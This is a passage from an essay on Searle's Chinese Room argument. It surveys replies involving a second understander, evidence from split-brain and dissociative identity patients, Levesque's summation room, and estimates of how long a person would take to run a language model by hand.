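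Block makes the division of labor easier to see by imagining the work as a job. The man's employers pay him to follow the program until five o'clock. He concentrates on the next instruction and doesn't try to guess what anyone is saying. If someone speaks to him in English during working hours, he still follows the program, so he asks them in Chinese to speak Chinese. He might even say a badly pronounced "No speak English", a phrase that the Chinese speaker simulated by the program once memorized, and he may not recognize it as English. From time to time he glances at his watch. Block classes these glances with a computer's noise and heat, which come from the machine and are not part of the program. At five he stops, and from then on he reacts to Chinese like any other monolingual English speaker.

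Block argues that the English system implements the Chinese one, and not the reverse, because the man follows instructions in English for making Chinese noises. The Chinese system's existence and plans also depend on the man's work schedule, while his don't depend on the Chinese system. Block shows this by imagining that each wants to change careers. If the man quits to become a magician, the Chinese system disappears. If the Chinese system decides to become a magician, it makes plans that it would express in Chinese, but at five o'clock the man goes home and the plans stay "on the shelf" until he is back at work. If the program tells him to make movements that would put him on a flight to China, he can quit.

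As Searle noticed, the Chinese system depends on the man's effort, but this doesn't show that the system has no mind. During the 1952 polio epidemic in Copenhagen, medical students worked in shifts to keep paralyzed patients breathing by squeezing rubber bags by hand. The patients still had plans, even though those plans depended on the students turning up for work. The comparison isn't exact, because the students only supplied air and the patients' own brains did the thinking, whereas the man carries out the steps of the supposed thinking himself. Any reason to deny that the Chinese system has a mind has to come from this difference.

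Block also changed the program. Schank's program could answer a few questions about a restaurant, but it is hard to imagine that program planning a career in magic. Block's program describes the symbol processing in the head of an actual Chinese speaker, with that speaker's memories and ambitions. This makes it far more natural to talk about a second person, but some of the example's appeal may come from our thinking of the real speaker, who did understand Chinese.

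Searle can accept every detail of the working day and still say that the only person there between nine and five is an English speaker doing a tedious job. Block does not claim to have refuted this. He says we will think of the man as implementing a Chinese-understanding system to the extent that we find the symbol-manipulation theory of mind plausible as an empirical theory. But he objects that Searle treats the man's unawareness of the Chinese system's thoughts as a reason to believe the system has none. Block calls this argument invalid and adds that in real cases of multiple personality, one personality is often unaware of the others.

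Block also doubts that the Chinese system is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be that system. Consciousness may depend more on how something carries out the symbol processing than on the processing itself. This doubt helps Searle, who has argued separately that only conscious beings can have thoughts about anything. If both are right, the Chinese system has no thoughts about hamburgers, however good its conversation. Block considers this the real heart of Searle's position, although he notes that Searle doesn't mention it in connection with the Chinese Room. Someone who believes in the second understander therefore has to say either that the system is conscious or that it can understand a story without being conscious.

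### Two people, or one inside another

Dennett had already suggested something similar in 1980, in his commentary on Searle's article. He was discussing a version in which the man has memorized the program and it also controls his body. Dennett thought that this story, if told in detail, suggests either that two people inhabit one body and one of them understands Chinese, or that the English speaker has in effect been engulfed by another person, who understands Chinese and much else.

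The second alternative reverses Searle's last objection, because the English speaker is now part of a larger person who speaks Chinese. Which description fits better seems to depend on how much of his time the man spends following the program. In Block's example he goes home at five, sees his friends and speaks English, so the English speaker seems to be the host. Suppose instead that he never stops. The program decides what he says at breakfast and whom he marries, and everyone who knows him knows him as a Chinese speaker. The English speaker would still be there following rules, but he would have little more of a life than the man in the original room. Asking him would be a strange way to settle whether the Chinese speaker understood anything.

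Cole, who imagined the conscious neurons, also thinks the man and the understander of Chinese would be different people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes the result as two people, one who speaks only English and one who speaks only Chinese. He points out that Searle says little about the conversation itself. If people outside ask in Chinese "How tall are you?", "Where do you live?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't describe Searle, express his beliefs or draw on his memories. His industriousness is the only one of his traits that will affect them. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, the man is not the one who understands.

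In a later argument, Cole imagines a single program that answers questions in Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers show one set of memories and opinions and the Korean answers show another, and each answerer denies knowing the other's language. One mind can't both know Korean and not know it, so if there are minds behind the answers, there are two. Neither can be the man's mind, and they can't both be the mind of the whole system.

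The conclusion of this argument is also conditional. A novelist can write letters from two characters who disagree about everything and share no language, and nobody thinks that this creates two new minds. The inconsistent opinions show that the characters are distinct, but not that either of them thinks. However, the novelist understands both sets of letters, so we don't need to look for another understander. The man understands neither his Chinese answers nor his Korean ones. If they express anyone's understanding, it must be that of whoever wrote the rules or of something the rules bring about. It may not be the rule-writer's, since the rule-writer may never have considered some of what the answers say, such as what the system ate for breakfast.

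Haugeland thinks the man's experience is the wrong place to look. Searle introduced the Chinese Room as a test for theories of mind, asking what it would be like if our own minds worked on the principles that a theory says all minds work on. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haugeland says that Searle now asks instead what it would be like for him to implement, consciously and in his own mind, the operations that the theory says are enough for "another mind". Haugeland considers the man's failure to understand Chinese irrelevant because the man is only the implementer.

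Haugeland seems right that Searle has changed the test. If the theory is true, the man's own mind already works on its principles when he reads English, yet he notices no symbol manipulation. He notices it when he follows the Chinese rules because he is doing it on purpose. The philosopher David Chalmers makes a related point by comparing the man to a "demon" who makes the causal connections happen. He says that the organization behind any Chinese experiences is quite distinct from the organization behind the demon's own. These arguments show that the man's experience of implementing a second mind would be the same whether or not that mind existed, but they don't show that it exists.

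Supporters of the virtual mind reply would add that the implemented mind is neither the man nor the whole system. Defenders of the systems reply don't need this claim, because they can say that the system itself understands Chinese.

### Is the second understander too convenient?

Harnad regards the extra understander as an ad hoc invention. He dismisses as "heroics" the idea that another conscious entity might appear in the man's head "multiple-personality-style", and says that even creationism could survive with the help of such speculations.

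The comparison with creationism is too harsh. A creationist who says that God planted the fossils is adding an assumption to protect a theory from evidence it didn't predict, whereas computationalism, as Perlis pointed out, did predict the second understander. But the claim that this understander exists is suspiciously hard to test. We can predict everything the man will write from the program alone, so a second understander would make no difference to what we observe. Nor do we know of anyone who has acquired a second mind by learning rules, or of any brain process that would make this likely. The computationalist's only evidence is whatever supports the theory in general.

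Penrose finds the second understander hard to believe in for a different reason. In a 2002 article quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines an India-sized version of the Chinese gym, with Indians doing the processing. He thinks it shows how implausible it is that a person's carrying out an algorithm could come with a "disembodied" understanding that "does not impinge in any way upon his own consciousness".

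The word "disembodied" is unfair, because the Chinese system would be in the same brain as the man and just as embodied. The system also has some effect on his consciousness, since he thinks about its rules and symbols all day. He misses only the symbols' meaning, which is what we should expect if they are in a code he can't read. Similarly, someone who copies out a letter in an unfamiliar language attends to the whole message without understanding it.

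The enlarged gym seems to weaken Penrose's case. It is at least surprising that one man could do all the work and know nothing of any understanding that results, but nobody would expect any of hundreds of millions of people to notice it when each does only a tiny part. Penrose also believes on other grounds, including an argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that computation can't account for consciousness. Someone who shares that belief will already find the second understander implausible. Someone who doesn't may find it no stranger for a nation of clerks to produce understanding than for a brain full of neurons to do so.

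### A joke in Chinese

In *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, Bishop (2020) imagines someone telling Searle the same joke twice, once in Chinese while he is following the rulebook and once in English. Searle may respond appropriately both times, but he will get the joke and "feel the laughter" only in English. Bishop concludes that the two situations really differ, and that in Chinese Searle only acts out an "as-if" understanding because the felt part of understanding is missing.

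Bishop's example shows convincingly that the man isn't amused, but his critics had already accepted that. The harder question is whether anything else is amused. Suppose the man has memorized the program and follows an instruction to laugh. He produces a good imitation of laughter while wondering what the noise is for. The laughter may express the amusement of a second understander, or there may be no second understander and nobody is amused. Bishop's example doesn't settle which is true.

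We can easily imagine the Chinese system explaining a pun, telling a better one and remarking that the joke is old. It is much harder to believe that the system *enjoys* anything, and this is what an opponent of the second understander really doubts. But people can also get a joke without being amused by it, as a tired comedy editor often does, so seeing why something is funny may not depend on feeling amused. Bishop would disagree. He quotes Harnad's view that it feels like something to know or mean something, and that without feeling we would only be acting as if we did. On that view, Block's doubt about whether the Chinese system is conscious is also a doubt about whether it understands.

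### Kaernbach's experiment

Most of this debate relies on imagination, but Christian Kaernbach tried to test the idea of a second mind. He reported negative results in 2005, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His participants learned the rules of a finite field, a small number system in which adding or multiplying always gives one of the same few numbers. In a field of five numbers, for instance, 3 + 4 gives 2, because counting starts again at 0 after 4. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters, so a rule might be only that D and E give C. The participants worked first from a table and later from memory, much as Searle's man first uses the ledger and then memorizes it. They mastered the rules but did not report knowing what the letters meant.

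This is a small-scale version of Searle's story, and it supports his claim that people can internalize rules for symbols without learning what the symbols stand for. It is much weaker evidence against a second understander. The reports came from the participants, who are in the position of the man in Searle's story. If the rules for arithmetic in code had created another mind, that mind could not have reported anything, because the rules produced only letters. Defenders of the systems reply also don't believe that such a simple set of rules would understand anything. A fair test would need a program complex enough that it might plausibly understand, and even then the experimenter would have to decide whether to believe its reports about itself.

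### Multiple identities

Block's appeal to multiple personality, now called dissociative identity disorder, is easier to check. Patients seem to have two or more identities, and one identity often reports that it can't remember what happened to another. Researchers disagree about how much trauma and suggestion each contribute to the disorder, but few doubt that many patients are sincere.

Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-identity autobiographical amnesia in patients with dissociative identity disorder*, tested whether the identities' memories are really separate. They compared 11 patients with 27 ordinary volunteers and 23 volunteers who pretended to have the disorder. The test relies on people being slower to press a key when they have to treat a detail from their own lives as meaningless. The patients took it in an identity that reported no memory of certain details from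 another identity's life, but their responses indicated that they recognized those details. Huntjens had earlier found similar transfer between identities with lists of words.

These results count against treating the disorder as a proven case of two minds with separate memories in one head. They suggest that the patient has one memory but experiences it as divided. But they also support part of Block's view, because they show that someone can sincerely deny knowing something even though their brain contains and uses that information.

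The man who has memorized the rulebook would perform differently on such a test. Suppose that the Chinese speaker in Block's program grew up in Chengdu. If we show the man a list of Chinese cities in English, he should react to "Chengdu" no differently from the others, because nothing connects the English name with the Chinese characters he handles. He might react to the characters themselves, but only as shapes he has seen many times. The patients seem to recognize what they say they have forgotten, while the man has never known what the characters mean. His separation is therefore more complete than theirs, and we can't infer from the disorder that such a separation would involve a second mind.

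### Split brains

Split-brain patients come closer to what Block needs. Surgeons had cut these patients' corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibers connecting the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others briefly showed them a word on the left side of a screen, so that only the right half of the brain received it. The left half controls speech in most patients, so a patient might say he had seen nothing, and then use his left hand, which the right half mainly controls, to pick out the object the word named.

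If we take this at face value, something in the patient's head has read and understood a simple word while the patient sincerely denies having seen it. That is a much better candidate than blindsight for a part that understands what the speaker doesn't. It also shows the risk of relying only on what the patient says, since the half of the brain that talks may be unable to report what the other half understands.

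More recently, in *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues studied two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. The patients could not compare pictures on opposite sides of the visual field, which fits the older findings. But they could report that something had appeared anywhere in the field, and could often say where and what it was, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. Pinto's group concluded that the patients had divided perception but undivided consciousness. Gazzaniga and others replied that one half of the brain may pick up cues from movements that the other half produces, which would make two conscious halves look like one. Neither interpretation is secure, so these cases do not prove that one head can hold two minds.

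Even if the older reading is right, the right half of a patient's brain differs from the Chinese system in ways that matter to Searle. It is living brain tissue, which he already accepts as the kind of thing that produces understanding. It learned what spoons are from years of using them before the operation. Neither half runs the other, so the silent half still exists if the talking half stops cooperating, whereas Block's Chinese speaker ceases to exist when the man quits.

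The two cases also keep information apart in different ways. In the split-brain patient, a surgical cut stops signals from crossing between the hemispheres. The man's brain is intact, and he attends to every symbol and can stop at any step to look at what the Chinese system is "remembering", but he can't interpret it. Anyone who believes in the second understander has to hold that his inability to translate the symbols can separate two minds as effectively as surgery can, even though one of them is deliberately carrying out every step of the other's processing.

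## Could anyone memorize such a rulebook, and would that person come to know Chinese?

Critics who believe in a second understander agree with Searle that the man himself knows no Chinese, however well he has memorized the rules. A smaller group of critics, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists separately from defenders of the systems reply, disputes even this. Some of them say that the man might understand Chinese after all, and others that the situation Searle describes is impossible. If the man did understand Chinese, the memorized-rulebook response would fail even without a second understander in his head.

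### When does following rules become understanding?

Robert Abelson, who worked with Schank on scripts, wrote one of the 1980 commentaries on Searle's article. In a passage that Damper quotes, Abelson asks, "At what point does a person graduate from 'merely' manipulating rules to 'really' understanding?"

As a child, Damper learned his multiplication tables by rote, and the more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt that he understood multiplication. He takes Searle's response to imply that someone who only memorizes steps never comes to understand. Damper asks whether it is obvious that the man who memorized the rulebook hasn't come to understand Chinese.

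The example may help Searle more than Damper. A child who has memorized that seven eights are 56 can work out how many eggs there are in seven boxes of eight, and can count them to check. She already knows what numbers are for, and she applies the memorized facts to things she can see. The man gets far more practice than she does, but he never applies what he has memorized in this way. Damper admits that the cases differ, since a teacher encourages the child to engage with the problem, while the man doesn't know that he is answering questions. If use is what turns rote learning into understanding, the man lacks what helped the child understand.

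Searle answers that this is a clear case, and that a programmed computer has zero understanding, whereas he partially understands German. Abelson asks where the boundary lies, but we can judge a case far from it without knowing that.

Damper replies that if the case were so clear, people would not have argued about it for so long. But they have mostly argued about whether the system understands Chinese. Few of them think the man does, so the length of the debate is poor evidence that his case is unclear.

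### Does the man now speak Chinese?

Schmied (2004), in *Demolishing Searle's Chinese Room*, points out that memorizing the rulebook changes who produces the answers. In the original room, if someone took the rulebook away, the man would be unaffected but the good answers would stop. So the room was answering the questions, not the man. Once he has memorized the program, he answers them himself. Schmied then argues roughly as follows:

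1. Before he memorized the program, the man didn't speak Chinese, and nobody can understand stories in a language without speaking it.
2. Now that he has memorized the program, we can't deny that he speaks Chinese.
3. So Searle needs some independent reason to deny that he understands it, and he gives none.

Step 1 is doubtful, because many children of immigrants can follow their parents' language without being able to speak it. More importantly, Searle never relied on that step. He says the man doesn't understand Chinese because the man has no idea what the symbols mean, and this is still true after he memorizes the rulebook.

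Step 2 depends on what "speaks" means. The man speaks Chinese in the sense of producing suitable sentences, but he doesn't say anything with them, just as a singer who has learned a Czech aria by ear isn't telling anyone in Czech that she is in love. The man does more than the singer, since he can answer questions he has never seen. Fluent answers are normally excellent evidence of understanding, and Schmied is right that Searle must give a reason to set them aside here. The reason is that the man can't use any of his Chinese to order lunch or follow a warning sign.

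According to Damper, Cole also wrote in 1984 that it was unclear whether the man fails to understand. Cole later developed the view that any understanding would belong to a different person. That view doesn't require the man to understand anything.

Searle allows that the man might pick up Chinese from the rules, as people pick up a language abroad. In his 1980 reply to his critics, he considers a rule that tells the man to pass the salt when somebody holds up a certain sign. Searle says the man would soon guess what the sign meant, and would then be starting to learn Chinese. But he adds that one could equally well describe a case in which the man has no way to attach a meaning to anything.

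The man might learn more from bare symbols than Searle supposed. McCarthy (1989) guessed that a linguist with a whole novel in Chinese, and no other information, could work out most of its words in a year or two, because a novel contains vastly more information than the tomb inscriptions and inventory lists scholars use to decipher ancient languages. He also argued, from experience with codes, that a long text rarely has more than one workable reading. An English text encoded by swapping each letter for another usually has only one solution once it is longer than about 20 letters. The man sees a great deal of Chinese and also knows the rules for answering it. If he is curious, he might notice that a few of the symbols behave like numerals and use them to work out others.

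He would then be learning Chinese, but through detective work that isn't part of the program. An incurious man could run the same program for just as long and learn no Chinese. If strong AI is true, running the program is enough to understand Chinese, so Searle's argument requires only that such a man be possible.

### Levesque's summation room

Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, argues that whether the man learns Chinese depends on the book. If it tells him to translate each question into English, think of a reply and translate that back, and the rest of it is a very good Chinese–English manual, then anyone who memorized it would learn Chinese as a second language. Searle needs a book that produces good Chinese but leaves its user ignorant of the language, and Levesque claims that no such book exists.

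Levesque admits that we don't know what a real rulebook for Chinese would contain, so he turns to a simpler room. A man who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sum. Levesque considers several books that might help the man.

With a lookup book, the man can find the total of twenty numbers without doing any addition. The book has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on through twenty levels, until he reaches a page with the total on it. If he memorized this book, he would be in the position Searle describes, giving perfect answers without the ability they seem to show.

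But the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰ (the usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰), so every atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ totals. A partial book of 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque considered the limit of what anyone could build, would have only a one in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

A book that does the job with a *method* is no bigger than a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table with the sum of every pair of digits, and instructions for using the table on one column at a time. Suppose the right-hand column contains 7, 8 and 6. The man starts with 000 and uses the table to get 007, then 015, then 021. He writes down the 1 and carries 02 to the next column. Levesque says that someone who memorizes this pamphlet has literally learned to add. He can add even if he has never heard of addition and the pamphlet uses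 unfamiliar symbols for the digits.

A cleverer book might avoid the impossible size, but Levesque argues that the man using it would still be adding. He imagines a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10²⁰ entries. The man uses it to combine each number on the list with a running total, so he does with ten-digit blocks what the rest of us do with single digits. For Levesque, adding means taking numbers apart, looking up small sums and putting the results together, in a way that easily extends to longer lists. Since nobody could store all the totals, he thinks any workable book would have to teach something like this.

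He then argues that Searle must explain why, if nobody can fake a single twelve-digit answer without really adding, we should believe that somebody could fake an unrestricted conversation in Chinese.

### Does a finite rulebook need general methods?

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, applies similar reasoning to the Chinese rulebook itself. People outside the room can ask, in Chinese, for the sum or product of any two numbers, such as 7,823 plus 4,567. There are infinitely many such questions, and a finite book can't list all the answers, so its arithmetical part must contain general methods of calculation.

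This proof requires more than a Turing test does. A native speaker asked to multiply two 300-digit numbers in conversation would refuse, so a book that gave a refusal as its reply would imitate her better than one that gave the product. But another of Choi's calculations doesn't depend on infinity. A table with a reply for every possible 100-word conversation, in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. Most of those conversations would be nonsense, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, the table would still need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

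Choi uses this contrast to define knowing. A system *memorizes* if its description has to grow with the number of different answers it can give. It *knows* a subject if its description stays the same size while the number of answers grows without limit. To measure this, Choi divides the logarithm of the number of independent answers, *N*, by the length of the description, *C*:

I = log N / C

The ordinary method for long multiplication needs a ten-by-ten table and some rules for carrying, which take about 800 bits. There are 10²ⁿ pairs of *n*-digit numbers, so *I* is about 6.6*n*/800, which rises with *n*. For a lookup table, *I* falls toward zero because each new answer needs a new entry.

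By this definition the rulebook knows arithmetic. Choi says this isn't the systems reply, because the knowledge belongs to the rulebook and not to the room as a whole. It is strange that a rulebook could know arithmetic even if nobody had opened it. But if the man has memorized the book, the general methods are in his head and he is using them, so one might say that *he* now knows arithmetic, as Levesque says of the man with the pamphlet.

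Levesque and Choi give good reasons to rule out a lookup book, but Searle did not rely on one. Schank's program applied general knowledge about restaurants to new stories, and Searle says his argument applies to any program. He can accept that the rulebook contains general methods and still deny that anyone who memorized them would know Chinese.

### From sums to hamburgers

It is natural to say that anyone who carries out the method for addition can add, because adding is little more than getting from some numerals to the right ones by a suitable route. Chess is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether someone who memorized Turing's chess program and worked out the moves in his head would know how to play chess, "albeit with an odd phenomenology". Perhaps he would, since he would make good moves. But he wouldn't know that he had an opponent or that he was trying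 to win.

A word like "hamburger" is harder still, because using it correctly involves more than relating it to other words. The man can put the Chinese word in the right place in a sentence, but he can't pick out a hamburger when someone asks for one in Chinese. The summation room has no obvious counterpart to this, since the man's whole task there is to turn numerals into other numerals.

Levesque could reply that people don't always know what they know. In his example, Bob speaks French, which is Alice's first language. Bob therefore knows how to speak Alice's first language, although he may not know that he does. Likewise, the man with the pamphlet can add without realizing it, and perhaps the man with the Chinese rulebook knows Chinese without realizing it.

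The comparison with Bob is weak because Bob is missing one fact about Alice but knows what the French words mean, while Searle's man doesn't know what any of the Chinese words mean.

If the arithmetic pamphlet uses unfamiliar symbols, the man gives perfect totals without knowing that the symbols are numbers, so he can't use his skill to check a restaurant bill. The participants in Kaernbach's experiment were in much the same position with their letters. We may be willing to say that such a man can add, but we would hesitate to say that he *understands* addition. Levesque says at the start that he won't need to distinguish knowing how to speak a language from understanding what someone says in it. This does little harm for addition, but the whole dispute about Chinese is over that distinction.

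Choi limits the argument more carefully, to subjects where we can specify which answers are correct and tell when two answers are really different, and where being correct doesn't depend on something like conscious experience. Within those limits, Choi says meaning simply *is* the selection and ordering of operations that produces correct answers. Many questions about restaurants would qualify. But the man's answers about restaurants are already correct, and Searle denies that this gives them any meaning for him. Choi's definition therefore assumes what Searle rejects. Searle's example can't refute a proposal about what to call meaning, but the proposal gives him no reason to change his mind.

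### How big would the rulebook be?

Levesque wrote that we could only "wave our hands" about the Chinese book. Engineers have since built language models, programs that can hold long conversations in Chinese, so we can estimate what memorizing one would take.

A language model writes one word-piece at a time, a word-piece being a short word or part of a longer one. It does this by calculating with a large collection of stored numbers called *parameters*. Take a small model with one billion of them. As a rule of thumb, it performs two operations per parameter for each word-piece, a multiplication and an addition. If the man performs one operation per second, then:

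- 1 billion parameters × 2 operations = 2 billion operations per word-piece
- 2 billion seconds ÷ 31.6 million seconds per year ≈ 63 years per word-piece

This assumes that he never sleeps and can multiply two long numbers in his head in a second. He also has to process the question before he can answer it, so if each is ten word-pieces long, the exchange will take him nearly 1,300 years. Choi mentions language models with about a trillion parameters. If a model used all of them for every word-piece, each word-piece would take the man 63,000 years.

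Storage is a less hopeless problem. Engineers often compress parameters to four bits each, which brings the billion-parameter model down to four billion bits, or 500 megabytes. This can be compared with several estimates of human memory, which measure different things. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used the rates at which people take in and forget material to estimate how much learned information an adult can draw on. In 2019 Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated only how much an English speaker has learned about the language, most of which concerns the meanings of words. Choi's figure measures the capacity of the connections between neurons in the brain, not how much anyone has learned.

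| What it measures | Approximate size in bits | Compared with the rulebook |
|---|---|---|
| Rulebook with one billion parameters | 4 billion | – |
| What an adult remembers (Landauer) | 1 billion | A quarter |
| What a speaker knows about English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 12.5 million | 1/320 |
| Storage in the brain's connections (Choi) | 100 trillion | 25,000 times |

By Landauer's estimate, the rulebook holds about four times as much information as an adult remembers. But newer estimates of the brain's capacity are far larger. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated from rat brain tissue that a single connection can store about 4.7 bits, which would raise the figure for a human brain to several hundred trillion bits. So a brain may have plenty of room for the rulebook.

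The difficulty is getting the rulebook into his memory. Landauer found that people retain roughly two bits per second of study, and at that rate the man would need another 63 years, without forgetting anything. The parameters would also look like a meaningless string of numbers to him, which is the hardest kind of thing to remember. In 2015 Rajveer Meena took almost ten hours to recite 70,000 digits of pi from memory, and the rulebook is about 17,000 times as long.

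Doing without scratch paper may be even harder than memorizing the rules. At each stage of the calculation, a model of this size typically produces a list of about two thousand numbers, and the next stage uses all of them. Choi cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Choi also points out that a person who multiplies reliably with a pencil fails without one, even though they follow the same rules.

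Someone could perhaps memorize a much smaller program, such as Schank's, but Damper says that no program based on scripts ever had a chance of passing the Turing test. A program that small gives us little reason to think that anything understands Chinese, and one that gave us more reason would be far too big to memorize.

### Does it matter that nobody could do it?

In his introduction to a 2002 collection of essays on the Chinese Room, which Damper discusses, the philosopher John Preston treats the complaint that the scenario is unrealistic as a misunderstanding. He says it is irrelevant in principle that a person would have to work unimaginably fast or might be unable to memorize the program. Einstein likewise asked what we would see if we rode on the front of a beam of light, which nobody can do.

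This is a good answer to anyone who objects only that the task is too long or the book too big. According to strong AI, anything running the right program understands, and that would include a man with a perfect memory who lived for a million years. His slowness is no reason to think he isn't running the program, so the estimate of 63 years per word-piece doesn't refute Searle.

Hofstadter's objection is harder to dismiss. In his 1980 commentary, he accuses Searle of inviting readers to identify with "a non-human which he lightly passes off as a human". To converse at normal speed, even with the small model, the man would have to perform billions of operations a second. When we imagine ourselves in his place, we probably picture shuffling a few cards and learning nothing from them. That tells us little about a being who could hold the entire program in mind and run it at full speed.

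Dennett wrote in 1991 that Searle had never adequately answered Hofstadter's "definitive refutation". Damper, who describes himself as neutral, finds that Searle had replied several times but had not obviously addressed the main criticism. He sympathizes with Searle, though, because Dennett doesn't make clear what the refutation is. It might be that the man does understand Chinese, that part of him does, or that no human could do what Searle describes.

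Preston's reply works against only the last of these. Hofstadter's point also raises doubts about our *judgment* of the case, and those doubts remain even if the case is possible. Damper makes this explicit by noting that Searle supposes someone could run the program in his head and also claims to know what it would be like, and to know that his readers know it too. Damper compares this with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat, which we can't answer by extrapolating from our own experience. Einstein could use established physics to work out what followed from his thought experiment, but we have no comparable theory of the mind.

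Searle can meet much of this objection by slowing the man down. Suppose he thinks at ordinary human speed but lives extremely long and forgets nothing. We then have a good idea of what he does in any given week, which is multiply and add. Nothing in that work gives him any hint about hamburgers, and it is hard to see how remembering all his other weeks would supply one. We have much less basis for judging the fast version of the man, who could survey thousands of conversations at once and might notice the kind of patterns from which McCarthy's linguist would work out the words. But Searle doesn't need the fast version unless his opponents say that understanding depends on speed.

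Damper's main objection is that Searle tells us too little. He calls this "undersupposing", Roy Sorensen's term for describing a thought experiment so vaguely that its audience has to fill in the details. People fill them in differently and then argue as though they were discussing the same case. For example, Searle doesn't explain how the program uses general knowledge, or how it would answer "what was the question that I asked just before the last one?" Damper says that Searle couldn't explain this, since nobody knew how to write such a program. Preston's reply doesn't answer this objection either, because a possible case can still be underdescribed.

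The missing details make less difference to the man's case now than they did when Damper was writing. If the rulebook is a language model, he memorizes a billion numbers and does arithmetic with them. No entry pairs a Chinese word with an English one, as Levesque's translation manual would, and no rule mentions salt. With these details filled in, it seems even clearer that he wouldn't learn Chinese. The model also looks like a counterexample to Levesque, because it is a real rulebook that produces good Chinese but would leave its user unable to understand it.

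According to strong AI, *some* program is enough for understanding, so Searle has to show that a person could run *any* candidate program, not just one, without understanding Chinese. He has a fairly good way to do this. If the rules hint at what the symbols mean, the people outside can rewrite them in a code that removes the hints but keeps the steps the same. Levesque accepts a disguise like this in the summation room.

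The missing details still matter a lot for the *system*. A program that keeps track of the conversation and draws on a large store of knowledge is a better candidate for understanding Chinese than one that matches a story to a script, even though the man would find both equally meaningless.

### Can a person run every program?

Mark Sprevak (2007), in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, points to a different kind of impossibility, arguing that Searle wrongly takes the Church–Turing thesis to show that the room can run any program.

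The thesis is, roughly, that a very simple idealized computer called a Turing machine can calculate anything that can be calculated by following definite steps. A person with enough time and paper can do everything a Turing machine does, and so can reach any answer that a program can. This doesn't show that the man can run every program, because two different programs can reach the same answers. In the lamp example, the man could give the right reply by running either of two programs, one that counted strokes and one that went "odd, even, odd".

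The right program for understanding Chinese might require thousands of units to change at the same moment, each in response to the others. A man working alone would then have to update them one by one, keeping a record of the old values until he finished. He would get the same results, but arguably by running a different program that imitates the first. If only the original program produces understanding, his failure to understand Chinese is not evidence about that program. Sprevak concludes that someone can accept Searle's argument and still believe that understanding consists in running a program.

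Giving the man more time or a better memory doesn't help, so Preston's reply doesn't answer this objection. However, the objection requires a strict view of what counts as running a program. Ordinary computers also imitate large networks by updating the network's units in batches, and few people would say this means they are running the wrong program. A computationalist who takes the strict view also has to partly give up the claim that a machine's physical details don't matter.

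Sprevak's objection is also of little use to a defender of the systems reply. Filipovic (2017), in *Chinese room and program identity*, calls it atypical because Sprevak, unlike other critics, agrees with Searle that there is no understanding in the room. As with Hayes's objection, if the man can't run the right program in his head, he couldn't run it in the original room either.

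## Does Searle's answer depend on the memorized rulebook at all?

Searle may not need the memorized rulebook to answer the systems reply. In a 1982 dispute with Dennett, he gave a reason for rejecting the reply that applies just as well if the rulebook stays on paper. Relying on that reason might let him avoid two problems with the memorized version. It seems to need a false principle about the parts of people, and it requires readers to imagine a man with a superhuman memory.

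### "Bits of paper"

The dispute goes back to an aside in Searle's 1980 article. Right after having the man memorize the rulebook, Searle says he is somewhat embarrassed to answer the systems reply at all because he finds it so implausible. The idea, he says, is that a person doesn't understand Chinese but the person together with "bits of paper" might. He finds it hard to see how anyone not "in the grip of an ideology" could believe this.

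Hofstadter and Dennett reprinted the article in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981) with a "Reflection" meant to refute it. They wrote that Searle's offhand mention of "a few slips of paper" showed how his own image had blinded him. Searle had never written those words. Reviewing the book in *The New York Review of Books* in April 1982, he accused the editors of fabricating the quotation, repeating it five times and basing their argument on it.

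Dennett apologized in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in June. He said the mistake was inadvertent and that future printings would correct it, but that nothing else in the Reflection would have to change. Searle thought the mistake mattered a great deal. He had made clear in his article that the program would fill a very large number of bits of paper, and he thought the editors' version of the systems reply relied on the program's size.

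Searle was right that "bits of paper" doesn't imply a small amount of paper, but the phrase makes the paper sound trivial, and he used it to make the systems reply look silly.

### The Library of Congress and the pizza

Dennett's letter is mostly about how the phrase "bits of paper" hides the scale of the system, since a person with some bits of paper doesn't sound very different from a person alone. He suggests imagining a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff, a "supersystem" that might well have powers none of its parts has. He considers this fairer to the example because a program that could pass any Turing test would be far grander than any written by then.

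Size alone is little evidence of understanding. A warehouse holding every telephone directory ever printed would be enormous, but nobody would say it understands anything. The library makes the systems reply harder to dismiss, but Dennett's argument still requires the parts to work together in the right way.

Searle had already answered Dennett in a private letter, which Dennett quotes. Searle wrote that however big the program is, the paper adds nothing to the neurophysiological powers of the man's brain, so the man with the paper is no different from the man alone. Dennett objected that nobody had said it did. Defenders of the systems reply credit the whole supersystem with understanding. Searle's remark does miss the point as an answer to the systems reply, but he later said that he hadn't meant it as one. He was only pointing out, he said, that the supersystem doesn't duplicate the brain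 capacities that let Chinese speakers attach meanings to symbols.

Dennett also took up Searle's comparison between a brain that understands English and a stomach that digests pizza. He replied that everything depends on the verb. A stomach digests pizza, but the person enjoys it, and looking inside him for a part that enjoys pizza is "a fool's errand". Dennett thought that people make the same error in the other direction when they argue that, because no subsystem understands Chinese, the supersystem doesn't either.

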